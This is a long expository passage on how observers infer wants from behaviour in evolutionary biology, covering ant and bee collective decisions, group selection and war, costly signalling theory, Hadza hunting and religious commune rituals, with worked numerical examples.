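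Colonies are not always consistent either. Sulis describes an experiment in which researchers forced rock ants out of a good nest and offered them a mediocre site and a poor one. When the ants had not inspected either site beforehand, they always chose the mediocre one. But if they had inspected a site before they had to move, they later avoided it in favour of an unfamiliar one, even when the unfamiliar one was worse. A utility function for these colonies would have to depend on what they had seen before as well as on nest quality.

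### Scouts that take the risk for others

When the ants choose a nest, they all end up living in it, but exploration divides the risks and benefits less evenly. A honeybee scout faces the danger herself when she searches for food or nest sites unknown to the colony. If she finds something good, she reports its direction and distance in a waggle dance, and her nestmates exploit it. Feinerman and Korman note that a solitary insect might have reason to hide the same discovery.

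Some invented figures show why selection can favour scouting. Suppose a bee that flies to a known patch brings home 1 unit of food and has a 1% chance of dying. A scout has a 2% chance of dying and usually finds nothing, but on one trip in ten she finds a patch from which her nestmates collect 50 units. If a worker's remaining life is worth 50 units to the colony, the ordinary trip is worth an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units and the scouting trip 5 − 1 = 4. The scout runs twice the risk, but she seldom has offspring of her own, so nearly all of her inclusive fitness comes from the colony's success.

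*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* reports that honeybees that meet danger at a food source can direct "stop signals" at nestmates recruiting others to it. This counts against a taste for danger, which an observer would probably attribute to the scout if they assumed she was acting for her own sake. A taste for novelty is more plausible, and an experimenter could test for this by offering a scout two equally safe feeders, one familiar and one new. If she favoured the new one, the taste would be her own, even though selection had favoured it for the colony's benefit.

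Ant colonies send out ageing workers as "expendable probes", in the words of AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 10*. Suppose a young worker has 20 days of work left, an old one has 5, and a trip outside carries a 10% chance of death. The colony loses two days of work on average if it sends the young worker, and half a day if it sends the old one. An observer who saw only the ants outside the nest might conclude that ants become braver as they age, when older ants may just have a different job.

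Behaviour that serves a colony is easily mistaken for evidence that each ant has the colony's goal. In PBS's *How ants respond to predators suggests superorganism capabilities*, Sasaki said, "Individual ants have goals to achieve collective tasks," and added that some go outside even though it is very risky. He was explaining why he would call an ant colony a superorganism but not a flock of starlings, which might coordinate its movements just as well. That distinction depends on whose interests the behaviour serves, and biologists can draw it without attributing a collective goal to any ant.

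### When a group counts as an agent

Okasha's condition for treating something as an agent is unity of purpose, meaning that the traits of its parts all serve a common goal. A starling flock doesn't meet this condition because each bird's traits serve that bird's own reproduction. An ant colony choosing a nest comes close to meeting it. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) attributes the ants' cooperation to high inclusive fitness, which aligns each worker's interests with the colony's success, so a worker gains nothing by steering the colony into a bad nest.

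A colony that is unified about one kind of decision may be divided about another. Honeybee workers lay eggs that other workers eat, and some fire ant workers kill queens that lack the version of a gene the workers carry. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a colony is unified about a particular kind of decision than whether it is an agent in general.

Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen set a stricter standard in 2009. They asked when selection would make groups appear to maximise their own fitness, as it can for individuals. According to *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis*, a response by Okasha and Paternotte, Gardner and Grafen concluded that only clonal groups and, to a lesser extent, groups that suppress reproductive competition among their members meet this standard.

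The earlier game of altruists and selfish animals shows why these conditions matter. In that game, a selfish animal paired with an altruist has all 20 of the pair's offspring. If the two animals in every pair are identical, as in a clone, no animal can gain at its partner's expense. Altruists then leave 11 offspring for every 5 that selfish animals leave, so they rise from 50% of the population to about 69% in one generation.

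Suppressing competition has a similar effect without making the partners alike, because an animal that can't take more than its share does best by increasing the total. Suppose pairs form at random but each pair must divide its offspring equally, so that both members of a mixed pair get 10. Altruists then average 10.5 offspring and selfish animals 7.5, whereas the selfish animals did better without the equal division.

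In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, Gardner (2019) says that biologists can treat a group as an agent only if selection within it is absent or negligible. Even then, he regards doing so as optional. When a white blood cell engulfs a bacterium, a biologist can treat the cell as maximising its inclusive fitness or treat the engulfing as part of the whole body's response to infection. Both descriptions give the same predictions because the body's cells are clones. Gardner judges such descriptions by whether they lead to testable predictions, which does not require the cell or the body to want anything.

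Okasha and Paternotte re-examine Gardner and Grafen's conditions. They distinguish two ways of understanding the link between selection and optimisation, which have different implications for whether groups can have adaptations. They also reconcile the approach with the biologist George Williams's older distinction between a fleet herd of deer and a herd of fleet deer. If a herd is fast only because each deer runs for its own life, its speed is not an adaptation of the herd.

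They also consider contextual analysis, a statistical method that tests whether an animal's group affects its success after accounting for the animal's own traits. Suppose fast deer leave 3 offspring and slow deer leave 1, whatever herd they live in. A herd with nine fast deer and one slow one leaves 28 offspring, and a herd with the opposite mix leaves 12. The Price equation treats the difference between these herds as selection between groups. Contextual analysis finds no group effect, because a fast deer does equally well in either herd. Williams would agree, and an observer should too, since nothing about these deer suggests that they run for the herd's benefit.

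An organism whose parts share a purpose can also choose inconsistently. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell whose parts have little reason to compete, yet *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that its preferences between foods change when experimenters add a third. *Temnothorax* colonies stay consistent when a decoy is added because of how they recruit, so their consistency alone does not show that selection made the colony an agent.

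### Did group selection make people fight?

Human groups rarely meet either of Gardner and Grafen's conditions, because their members are not clones and compete with each other for mates, wealth and status. Yet people sometimes risk their lives in war for large groups of strangers, and some researchers think selection between groups helped make them willing to.

Darwin argued in 1871 that a tribe with many members ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. But he also saw that the bravest men would die more often and so would leave fewer children on average than other men in the tribe.

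A simple model shows how the two effects compare. Suppose fighting costs a person *c* offspring, while members of an all-fighter group gain *b* offspring over members of a group with no fighters, and the gain grows in proportion to the share who fight. Let *F* be the fraction of the variation in willingness to fight that lies between groups, as opposed to between members of the same group. Fighting spreads when

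*Fb* > *c*.

If fighting reduces reproduction by 0.02 offspring and 5% of the variation lies between groups, *b* has to exceed 0.4, so winning would have to make a very large difference to reproduction. The formula has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with *F* in place of relatedness.

Cultural group selection makes the condition easier to meet. People who marry into a group or are captured by it bring their genes but may adopt local customs, so groups can differ more in customs than in genes. If 25% of the variation lies between groups, *b* has to exceed only 0.08. For a custom, *b* and *c* would count the people who learn it as well as the children who inherit it. A group can also reduce the disadvantage of fighting by punishing those who refuse and rewarding those who go. Groups with such customs may conquer others, or their neighbours may copy the customs.

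Tooby (2012), in *Genic Selection and Adaptationism*, argues against using group selection in such explanations. He expects most researchers to agree that, kin selection aside, a trait cannot evolve if it lowers its bearers' fitness on average. Fighting can still evolve under this rule in the model above. Whenever *Fb* exceeds *c*, fighters have more offspring than non-fighters across the whole population because they are more often in winning groups, even though they have fewer than the non-fighters in their own groups. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to call such a trait harmful to the individual.

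Tooby says that nobody has established a clear case of a human genetic trait that selection opposes within groups but favours between them. He also thinks people infer sacrifice too readily from cooperation. Suppose a one-dollar lottery ticket returns one dollar on average and a four-dollar ticket returns sixteen. If four people with a dollar each pool their money, each gets back four dollars on average, so the group gains without anyone giving anything up. A raid might work in the same way if the raiders share what they take.

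He makes a similar complaint about experiments on "altruistic punishment", in which people pay to punish others for behaving unfairly. When participants can only punish or do nothing, every mistake counts as altruistic punishment. This weakens one line of evidence that people evolved to care about their group, though it would not explain a difference in punishment between two conditions if mistakes were equally common in both.

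Tooby was replying to *The False Allure of Group Selection*, an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker argued that we should expect selection to favour people who can persuade, deceive or force others into sacrificing themselves for a group, and people who can resist such pressure. He did not think we should expect it to give people an innate tendency to sacrifice themselves. On this view, an army may fight well because its leaders control its soldiers.

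The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew replied that Pinker was wrong to reject function at the level of groups. Genes conflict within a body, but biologists still explain the shape of the pelvis by how it helps a person walk. Similarly, workers in a bee colony conflict over egg-laying, but the cooling system of a termite mound can be explained only by how it serves the colony. This is a good reply to the claim that groups can never have functions, but it does not show that human armies resemble termite mounds, because a war can serve a few members of a group at the expense of the rest.

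### Shared risk without a group

Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, argue that shared risk alone can make selection appear to act on groups. They start from the valley and plateau model, in which individuals never interact. Yet an outsider could easily think these individuals were spreading the risk for the good of the group.

Zhang and colleagues extend the model by letting lineages differ in how the environment affects them. In their example, people on an island can farm or mine, and their success depends on both the weather and the terrain. The fastest-growing lineages have a balanced exposure to the two. One lineage might get this balance from farming alone, so all its members farm. Another might depend only on the weather when it farms and only on the terrain when it mines, so its members do best by doing some of each.

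The lineages grow equally fast, but an observer would see one as a tribe devoted to farming and the other as a tribe that could not decide. If the environment suddenly changed, selection would make the surviving population more alike over the following generations. This could look like coordination even though nobody had copied or communicated with anyone else.

Zhang and colleagues' model does not support their broad conclusion that biologists do not strictly need a separate theory of group selection to explain altruism and cooperation. In the model, nothing an individual does affects anyone else's number of offspring, whereas a soldier who holds a bridge changes what happens to the people behind him. Shared risk might help explain why some members of a lineage go on a dangerous expedition while others stay at home, but it cannot explain why someone would die to protect the others. The model's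 "groups" are also just collections of individuals with the same inherited characteristics, which real armies and villages seldom are.

### What a fighter might want

Suppose a soldier accepts a 10% chance of death in a battle, and his presence raises his side's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. An observer who assumes that he cares only about survival and victory would infer that victory is worth at least 100 times as much to him as his life (0.1/0.001). But if deserters have a 20% chance of execution, fighting is the safer choice, and he could choose it without caring about victory at all. The observer's estimate of his loyalty therefore depends almost entirely on what the record includes about the consequences of desertion.

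None of the evolutionary explanations settles his motive, though they make some motives more likely than others.

| Why people came to fight for groups | What a fighter might want | What should change his willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic group selection | The group's success, or revenge on its enemies | A greater threat to the group, even if nobody would know whether he fought |
| Cultural group selection | To do what he learned was right, or to avoid punishment | A different upbringing, or the end of the punishment |
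| Benefit to the individual | Loot, safety or status, or the group's success for its own sake | A smaller share of what the group gains |
| Coercion or deception by leaders | To survive, or to serve a cause he misunderstands | Freedom to leave, or accurate information |
| Shared risk | Nothing that concerns the group | Little within his lifetime, if he inherited a fixed tendency |

The first and third explanations are especially easy to misread. Genetic group selection could produce a person who loves his country or one who just gets angry at strangers. And if fighting usually benefited the fighter, he might still be sincerely loyal. Biologists' terms "selfish" and "altruist" don't describe what a person feels. Tooby points out that, by their definitions, a mother who sacrifices herself for her children is selfish, while one who starves them to pay her drug dealer is an altruist, because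 she lowers her own fitness to benefit someone unrelated.

A person also belongs to several groups, and the same act can serve more than one of them. A soldier who stays at his post might be protecting his country, his family or the six people in his trench, or showing his comrades that they can rely on him. Moving him to a unit of strangers would help separate loyalty to his friends from loyalty to his country. Letting him leave without punishment, provided he had somewhere else to go, would show whether the threat of punishment had kept him there.

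## Costly signals: the missing audience

A soldier who stays at his post may be showing his comrades that they can rely on him. If so, part of what he gains comes from how they treat him afterwards, which an observer who watches only him will miss. Economists and biologists call such an act a costly signal, meaning that the risk or sacrifice it involves makes it credible evidence of a hidden quality or commitment.

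### Why the weak do not imitate

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence published a model of hiring in which employers pay educated workers more even though education makes nobody better at the job. Able applicants need less money, time and effort to get the same education, so a long education is good evidence of ability. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, point out that this model closely resembles Grafen's 1990 model of animal display.

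Suppose individuals are either strong or weak, and onlookers such as possible mates cannot tell which. Being taken for strong adds 6 to an individual's payoff, and being taken for weak adds nothing. Each unit of display, perhaps an hour of singing, reduces a strong individual's payoff by 1 and a weak one's by 3. Onlookers treat individuals as strong if they display at least a certain amount.

| Units onlookers require | Weak individual's gain from displaying | Strong individual's gain from displaying |
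|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 6 | −12 | 0 |

If onlookers require only 1 unit of display, the weak gain by imitating the strong, so everyone displays and the onlookers learn nothing. At 2 units or more, the weak lose at least as much as they gain by imitating. The strong then display 2 units, losing 2 for a net gain of 4. Onlookers could demand more, and the strong would still benefit from displaying anything under 6 units, but 2 is the least that separates them from the weak. In Grafen's version, quality varies continuously, and better males display more because each extra unit harms them less.

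An observer who leaves out the onlookers sees strong individuals lose 2 and get nothing in return. To explain this, the observer has to invent another taste, an enjoyment of displaying that is worth at least 2 and runs out after exactly two units.

The strong may even prefer that nobody displayed. Suppose 80% of individuals are strong. If nobody displayed, onlookers would treat everyone as average, which might be worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 to each, more than the 4 that a strong individual gains by displaying. But as long as onlookers take a missing display as a sign of weakness, a strong individual would lose by stopping alone. Someone who tried to help the strong by giving them more chances to display would be giving them something they would rather do without.

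### Does the cost keep the signal honest?

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments such as the peacock's tail are reliable signals because they burden the male. He called this the handicap principle and later extended it to all signals. Many biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Grafen concluded from his model that Zahavi was right and that "only costs enforce honesty".

Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen misread his own model. Zahavi held that selection favours waste because it makes the signal convincing. In Grafen's model, each male invests the amount that maximises his fitness, given his condition, and selection favours the display despite its fitness cost. Penn and Számadó accept the model but reject the handicap principle, for which they find no theoretical or empirical support.

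A signal's honesty depends on what a weak individual would lose by imitating it, not on what the strong lose by displaying. In the example above, if displaying cost the strong nothing, 2 units would still cost the weak 6, so the signal would be just as honest and the strong would gain 6 instead of 4. A high cost does not by itself make a signal honest. If a unit cost everyone 3, any display worth making for the strong would also be worth making for the weak, so it would reveal nothing. Honesty can also depend on what the strong and the weak would each gain from being taken for strong. If a unit cost everyone 2, but being taken for strong was worth 6 to the strong and only 3 to the weak, 2 units would again keep the weak from displaying.

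Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved a general version of this. A broad class of signalling games, including Grafen's, has infinitely many honest equilibria, and the signaller's cost at these equilibria can take any value, including a negative one. A negative cost means that the signaller would benefit from the act even if nobody responded to it.

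An honest signal can also be fun, which complicates the observer's task. A strong individual might enjoy the first two hours of singing and still give onlookers good evidence of its strength. So even if an observer shows that an act impresses others, the individual may also like doing it. Nor does showing that an act is demanding establish that it is a signal.

### What Hadza hunters are after

Anthropologists have argued for decades over whether men's hunting is a signal of this kind. The best-known case is the Hadza, a population of about 1,000 in northern Tanzania, several hundred of whom still live mostly or entirely by hunting and gathering. The men hunt large animals such as impala, zebra and giraffe. They usually fail, and when they succeed, most of the meat goes to other families.

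In *More Lessons from the Hadza about Men's Work* (2014), Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones compare their records from the 1980s with those that anthropologists Brian Wood and Frank Marlowe collected about twenty years later. Large animals here are those weighing at least 40 kg.

| | Hawkes and colleagues | Wood and Marlowe |
|---|---|---|
| Days of hunting (one man for one day) | 2,072 | 2,297 |
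| Large animals taken | 71 | 46 |
| Chance of a large kill per man per day | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Hunter's household's share | About 10% of the animal's live weight | 42% of the meat at first sharing in camp, 18% after later sharing |

The shares differ partly because Wood and Marlowe included skins, which often go to the hunter, and left out whatever people ate at the site of the kill.

Hawkes and colleagues argue that men who wanted to feed their families would hunt differently. Hunters usually saw small animals several times a day but seldom tried hard to catch them. In 1990 the team gave men food and a wage to catch as many small animals as they could. Over 28 days of hunting with a researcher present, the men caught 12 by chasing them, about six times the usual rate. They also went after large animals 19 times on those days and caught none.

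Searching for large animals yielded 0.78 kg per hour, of which the hunter's household could expect about 0.08 kg. Pursuing a small animal he had already found yielded at least 0.23 kg per hour, and Hawkes and colleagues assumed that his household kept all of it. An observer who assumed that men hunt only to feed their families would have to conclude that a man who ignored small animals valued a kilogram of zebra about three times as much as a kilogram of hare. Hawkes and colleagues conclude instead that men compete for standing. News of a very large kill spreads to other camps, usually with the hunter's name, and a reputation for success makes a man a more attractive ally and a more worrying rival.

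Wood and Marlowe defend the older view that men hunt to provide for their households. They found that a hunter's family got more of his meat than any other family. Married men with children at home brought food to camp on 42% of days, compared with 28% for single men. Hawkes and colleagues accept that men favour their own families when sharing, but reply that this doesn't explain why they choose prey that leaves so little for their own households.

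Another defence of family provisioning, from Michael Gurven and Kim Hill, is that the meat a man gives away eventually feeds his family too if other hunters repay him. Gurven had argued that Hadza men who gave more meat also received more. Hawkes and colleagues found no sign of repayment in 20 distributions they weighed. They attribute Gurven's result to time in camp, since men who stayed longer had more chances both to give and to receive. They add that a few men supplied most of the meat. In Wood and Marlowe's camps, the best seven of 63 hunters brought in 55% of the calories from large animals and the middle seven only 3.5%, so most men would have been permanently in debt.

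The argument from small animals is weaker than it looks. With Wood and Marlowe's shares, large game brings the household 0.083 kg per hour and the least rewarding small game 0.108 kg, so the implied preference for zebra over hare falls from a factor of three to about 1.3. The small-game rates also apply only while a man is pursuing an animal he has found. Over a whole day, hunters in the experiment took 0.41 kg of small game by pursuit. If their households ate 47% of it, as Wood and Marlowe's figures suggest, they got 0.19 kg, compared with 0.34 kg from large game. A man who gave up large game altogether might feed his family less well.

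Hawkes and colleagues need only the narrower claim that a man should take the small animals he meets while looking for large ones, and that claim still holds with either set of shares. They also stress that averages hide long stretches without meat, which matter because children have to eat every day. In two of Wood and Marlowe's camps, the men took one large animal in 901 days of hunting.

Even if men don't hunt mainly for their families, they may not be hunting to show off. A signal works only if its audience can learn from it, and large kills are so rare that luck hides much of the difference in skill. An average hunter, with a 3.4% chance of a large kill each day, has about a 35% chance of killing nothing large in 30 days, while a man half as good has about a 60% chance. Neighbours would learn little from one month, though they could learn a good deal from several years. The simple signalling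 model also doesn't explain why poor hunters keep trying, since weak individuals in it never display. The anthropologist James Woodburn thought that perhaps half of Hadza men might fail to kill even one large animal in a year.

*Costly signaling and the handicap principle in hunter-gatherer research* (2019), a critical review, points out that anthropologists who explain hunting as a signal cite the same theory as zoologists, although the two literatures have developed separately. Penn and Számadó's criticism therefore applies to both. The food that a hunter forgoes shows that hunting requires a sacrifice, but to show that it is an honest signal, an anthropologist would also need evidence that good hunters give up less for their reputation than poor ones would, or gain more from it.

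O'Connell, Hawkes and Blurton Jones (2025), in *Targeting the Hunting Hypothesis*, still hold that the Hadza evidence contradicts the view that men's provisioning gave rise to the nuclear family. They think that food from older women changed human life histories in ways that favoured men who guarded their mates.

### Rituals as signals of commitment

People also use costly acts to judge one another's loyalty, and so infer preferences from behaviour themselves. A group that shares food or defends itself together attracts people who want the benefits without doing the work, and anyone can promise to cooperate. Sosis and Alcorta's *Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred* reviews the theory that religious rituals such as fasting, painful initiations and hours of prayer solve this problem by deterring people who do not mean to cooperate, so that members can trust those who remain.

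A ritual can separate believers from others even if it takes the same time and effort from everyone. Sosis and Alcorta suggest that believers find this less of a burden or expect more in return, for example a pleasant afterlife. An observer who concluded that worshippers want to worship could therefore be partly right. In the earlier model, strong individuals could display without enjoying it, but such a ritual works only because people differ in what they want or believe.

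In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested the theory on 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States. Communes have to get people to work for a common store, so those with more committed members should last longer. Sosis and Bressler searched historical sources for 22 kinds of requirement, including fasting, celibacy, giving up coffee or meat, and handing over one's property. The 30 religious communes imposed an average of 7.0 requirements, compared with 3.0 for the 53 secular ones.

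Among religious communes, those with more requirements lasted longer (*p* < 0.001). Among secular communes, the relationship was not significant (*p* = 0.31). The theory does not obviously predict this difference, because giving up meat is as much of a sacrifice in a socialist commune as in a religious one. Sosis and Alcorta conclude that sacredness must add something. They suggest that nobody can disprove a religious justification for a rule, and that rituals arouse emotions that are hard to fake.

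The requirements may also have kept communes together without signalling anything. A member who had handed over his property had less to live on if he left, whether or not he was committed. Long-lived communes also had more time to add rules and may have left fuller records. In *The Success of American Communes*, Thies analysed 281 communes founded between 1683 and 1937 and likewise found that communes that induced more commitment were more likely to succeed. But communes that allowed some private property were also more likely to succeed, which suggests that demanding more sacrifice is not always better.

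Ruffle and Sosis (2003) studied individuals instead, in an experiment on Israeli kibbutzim (communal settlements). Two anonymous members of the same kibbutz each decided how much to take from an envelope containing 100 shekels. If their requests came to more than 100, both got nothing. Otherwise each kept what they had asked for, and the experimenters increased the remainder by half and split it equally between the players. Two players who took nothing got 75 each, while two who took 50 each got only 50. But as long as the requests totalled no more than 100, each extra shekel a player took reduced that player's share of the remainder by only 0.75, so a selfish player would take as much as the limit allowed.

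Religious men took less than religious women, secular men or secular women. Orthodox men, unlike women, must pray together three times a day, which takes up to two hours in total. The more often religious men attended synagogue, the less they took. Religious men who did not attend daily took about as much as religious women.

Because the players were anonymous, taking little could not improve anyone's reputation. This makes the game better evidence of what a person wants than attendance at prayers, which the whole kibbutz can see. But a selfish player who expected a greedy partner would also take little, to keep the total under 100. The observer therefore needs to know what each player expected. The experiment also cannot show whether prayer made men more cooperative or cooperative men prayed more often. Their attendance was a signal of cooperativeness only if they were more cooperative to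 begin with.

### An omitted audience or a wrong level?

Selection among individuals is enough to explain why strong individuals display, since they do better by displaying than by staying quiet. An observer who thinks they love to display is therefore right about the level of selection, but makes the mistake of not recording how onlookers respond.

An observer can tell an omitted audience from a wrong level by adding up everything the act brings the individual, including what others do in return. For the display, the sum is 6 − 2 = 4, so the act benefits the individual. For the animals that sometimes nest on the plateau, nothing onlookers do makes up for the lost offspring, and only the growth of their lineage explains the habit. Recording more about the individual's circumstances can correct for an omitted audience, but correcting a wrong level requires dropping the assumption that the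 behaviour serves the individual.

Hadza hunting is easy to misclassify because it benefits the whole camp. In the camps Wood and Marlowe studied, large game gave households other than the hunter's about 5 million kilocalories. Hawkes and colleagues estimate that these households would have received less than a fifth of that if the men had concentrated on small game. Someone who saw only how the meat was shared might conclude that men hunt for the good of the group, or that selection between groups made them do so. If hunters benefit through their reputation, the camp's gain is a by-product and neither conclusion follows.

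Signals of commitment are a harder case. If a member loses 2 by performing a ritual and gains 6 from the trust it earns, the net gain is 4, as in the model of strength, and selection between groups isn't needed to explain the ritual. If the member loses 7 instead, performing it leaves them worse off by 1. The custom might then survive because strict groups outlast lax ones, through the kind of cultural group selection that some researchers use to explain bravery in war. It might also survive because leaders punish anyone who refuses.

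The study of communes cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because Sosis and Bressler measured how long communes lasted, not how well their members did. A better test would compare strict and lax members of the same commune. If strict members received enough extra help to make up for their sacrifices, the benefit to individuals could explain why they complied. If they did worse than lax members while strict communes outlasted lax ones, the observer would have reason to explain their compliance by its benefit to the group.

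A custom can also have a separate explanation at each level. A member may fast because fasting earns trust, while the fasting rule became common because communes with the rule survived. An observer who wants to know what the member gains from fasting needs the first explanation.

### A taste for the act or a wish for its effect

The numerical model also suggests a way to distinguish a strong individual that wants others to think it is strong from one that simply enjoys displaying. Both display 2 units at first, but they respond differently when circumstances change.

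| Change | Wants others to think it strong | Enjoys displaying |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see the display | Stops | No change |
| Onlookers can measure strength directly | Stops | No change |
| Being taken for strong is worth 9 instead of 6 | Displays 3 units | No change |
| A unit costs the weak 2 instead of 3 | Displays 3 units | No change |
| A unit costs the strong 0.5 instead of 1 | No change | Probably displays more |

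The last two rows are the most surprising. Someone who wants the effect of a display has to respond to other people's costs, because these determine how much display onlookers require. If a new machine lets weak singers sing with less effort, strong singers who want recognition have to sing for longer, even though their own ability hasn't changed. These predictions assume that onlookers have had time to adjust their standards.

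Removing the audience is the simplest test, but it is hard to do properly. An anthropologist who follows a hunter to see what he does alone becomes an audience. A person who prays in private may believe that God is watching. Someone who learned to do something for praise may keep doing it alone out of habit, or because they have come to enjoy it. And an animal that displays only in front of others may be reacting to their presence without wanting them to believe anything. This distinction between the function of a behaviour and the motive for it applies well beyond signals.

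Hadza men's behaviour away from camp is still informative. According to Woodburn, a man on his own who kills a small animal usually cooks and eats it on the spot. In *Eat First, Share Later* (2016), Berbesque, Wood and colleagues found that men ate more while out foraging than in camp, and that honey provided 85% of the calories they ate while out. In camp, men ate on average only 8% of the calories they had brought back. Berbesque and colleagues cite this figure as a warning against relying on camp observations alone. An observer who never left camp might mistake the men for extraordinarily selfless providers, not knowing that they had already eaten.

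Stibbard-Hawkes, Amir and Apicella (2023), in *A cost for signaling*, more directly tested the wish to show off. They offered 196 Hadza adults two games of foraging skill, one of aiming and one of searching. Some people had to give up honey to play, and some could win a coloured bracelet that would show others they had succeeded. When the aiming game was free, everyone wanted to play. Most people would not give up honey to continue with either game. Men were more willing to do so than women, and younger people, especially young men, were more willing than older people.

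The difference between men and women fits the view that men care more about advertising their skill, but the general reluctance to give up food for this counts against a strong wish to advertise. However, a bracelet from a visiting researcher may be worth much less than a reputation as a hunter. The free aiming game may have been popular because people enjoyed the aiming itself or the chance to be seen doing it well.

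A cleaner test would let a hunter send a zebra to camp without anyone learning who had killed it. If he hunted for reputation, he would have little reason to go out. If he wanted the camp to eat, he would have as much reason as before. If he cared mainly about his own children, his decision would depend on how much of the meat would reach them.

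## What was selected and what is wanted

A hunter may anonymously send a zebra to camp because he wants people to eat. He still wants this even if the desire spread because it improved his ancestors' reputations. Many biologists and philosophers would draw the same distinction between what an individual wants and why the trait spread for every behaviour discussed so far. An observer interested in wants therefore seems not to need to consider selection at all.

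This objection works well against the borrowed goal, the error of treating what selection maximised as the individual's own aim. It works less well against the invented taste, because selection can also produce behaviour that matches no want, and an observer may still mistake that behaviour for a choice.

### Function and mechanism

Mayr (1961) explained the distinction with a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The bird eats insects and would have starved there in winter. It had also inherited a tendency to respond to the season, which the screech owl nesting next to it lacked. Mayr called these the ultimate causes of its departure. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air that arrived that day.

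The ethologist Niko Tinbergen proposed a similar division in 1963. He asked what triggers a behaviour, how it develops in the individual, how it helps the animal survive and how it evolved. If the warbler wants anything when it leaves, that want is part of the trigger. Starvation can explain why warblers migrate even if no warbler has ever thought about starving. *Cause and effect in biology revisited* notes that Mayr's account was still widely accepted fifty years later, though its influence had been both positive and negative.

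Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argued that many researchers had merged the two kinds of explanation. In their view, animals do not strive for fitness but carry out adaptations, which are mechanisms that selection built under past conditions. The two are easy to confuse because evolution superficially resembles the pursuit of a goal, and some animals' brains do contain mechanisms that pursue goals. An animal's behaviour promotes fitness today only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, likewise wrote that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past.

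Taste illustrates the difference. People's taste buds evolved where calories were harder to get, and they still respond as they did then. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds served fitness directly, someone whose diet had too many calories and too few micronutrients might start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

A chess program follows instructions, but describing it as trying to win is useful because that predicts good moves even in positions its programmers never saw. One could argue that an animal carrying out its adaptations is pursuing fitness in the same way, but describing a person as trying to maximise fitness predicts the wrong meal once cheeseburgers become cheap.

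### Altruism in evolution and in the mind

In 1998 the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson applied the same distinction to altruism. An act is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, even if the actor has no mind. It is altruistic in the psychological sense if the actor wants another's good for its own sake, whatever the act does to anyone's fitness. A parent who gets up at night for a crying baby may be altruistic only in the psychological sense.

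Suppose biologists discovered that parental love spread because groups of loving parents outlasted other groups, not because those parents had more surviving children. This would not change what a father wants when he runs into the road after his daughter. He wants her to be safe, and an observer who inferred this would be right whichever level selection acted on.

Sober and Wilson argued that selection probably gave the father a direct concern for his child, not just a desire to relieve his own fear, because direct concern is more reliable. A father who cares about his daughter only has to notice that she is in danger, while one who cares only about his own feelings must also become distressed and see that helping her is the best way to end the distress. If each extra step works 95% of the time, the second father helps in only about 90% of the cases in which the first would. This argument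 isn't decisive, since selection could also have made the distress very reliable. If the father were offered a pill that would end his worry but leave his daughter in the road, his choice would show which motive he had.

Sincere motives can also evolve because they benefit the person who has them. Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, describes the economist Robert Frank's argument that people who seem trustworthy attract better partners, and that the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Honesty may therefore have evolved because of these benefits, even if an honest person never thinks about them.

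### Why not simply want offspring?

If selection can produce wants, it is puzzling that people want food, sex and status, which matter to selection only as means to reproduction. Economists have tried to explain this by treating evolution as a principal-agent problem, like that of an owner who relies on a manager. In Robson's version, nature is the owner and the individual is the manager. The metaphor shows which information each side lacks. The individual can see where today's food is, which is information selection could not have supplied. But one lifetime is too short to learn which foods lead to more offspring, whereas selection has in effect tested them over many generations.

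Robson and Robalino show why individual experience is a poor substitute for an inborn preference. Suppose option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has the reverse odds. One animal wants only offspring and at first knows nothing about the options. It tries each once and commits to whichever did better, choosing at random if they tie. It settles on A only two-thirds of the time and averages about 1.56 offspring from its final choice. An animal born with a liking for A always chooses it and averages 1.67. If their lineages started out equal in size, the second animal's would be almost twice as large after ten generations.

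Robson compares such likings to the scores in a chess program. The program cannot search every line of play to the end of the game, so it scores each piece by how much that piece usually contributes to winning. Similarly, an animal that values food can compare new places to forage without tracing each meal's effect on its descendants.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, consider two conditions under which individuals would not need such indirect wants. If they knew everything relevant to reproduction, they could simply want offspring. If they had an evolved response to every local circumstance, they could act as automatons with no wants at all. Rayo and Robson find neither condition realistic. People are not born knowing, for example, that a mate's immune system affects their children's health, but mates with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to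 them.

Their solution is a utility function that adds the value of acts such as eating to the value of offspring. Someone with this function will accept what they estimate to be fewer expected offspring in exchange for more food. Their estimate is incomplete, but the extra liking for food corrects for this in the conditions that shaped the function. An observer who saw the trade would be right to infer that the person values food for itself, even though the trade increased the number of offspring.

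### Wants that depend on the situation

The resulting wants need not be stable. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, suppose that an individual decides whether to accept an option, such as a meal, by adding the pleasure of the act to its estimated effect on the chance of surviving to reproduce. This pleasure can correct estimates that are systematically wrong, though it would only distort the decision if the estimates were perfect.

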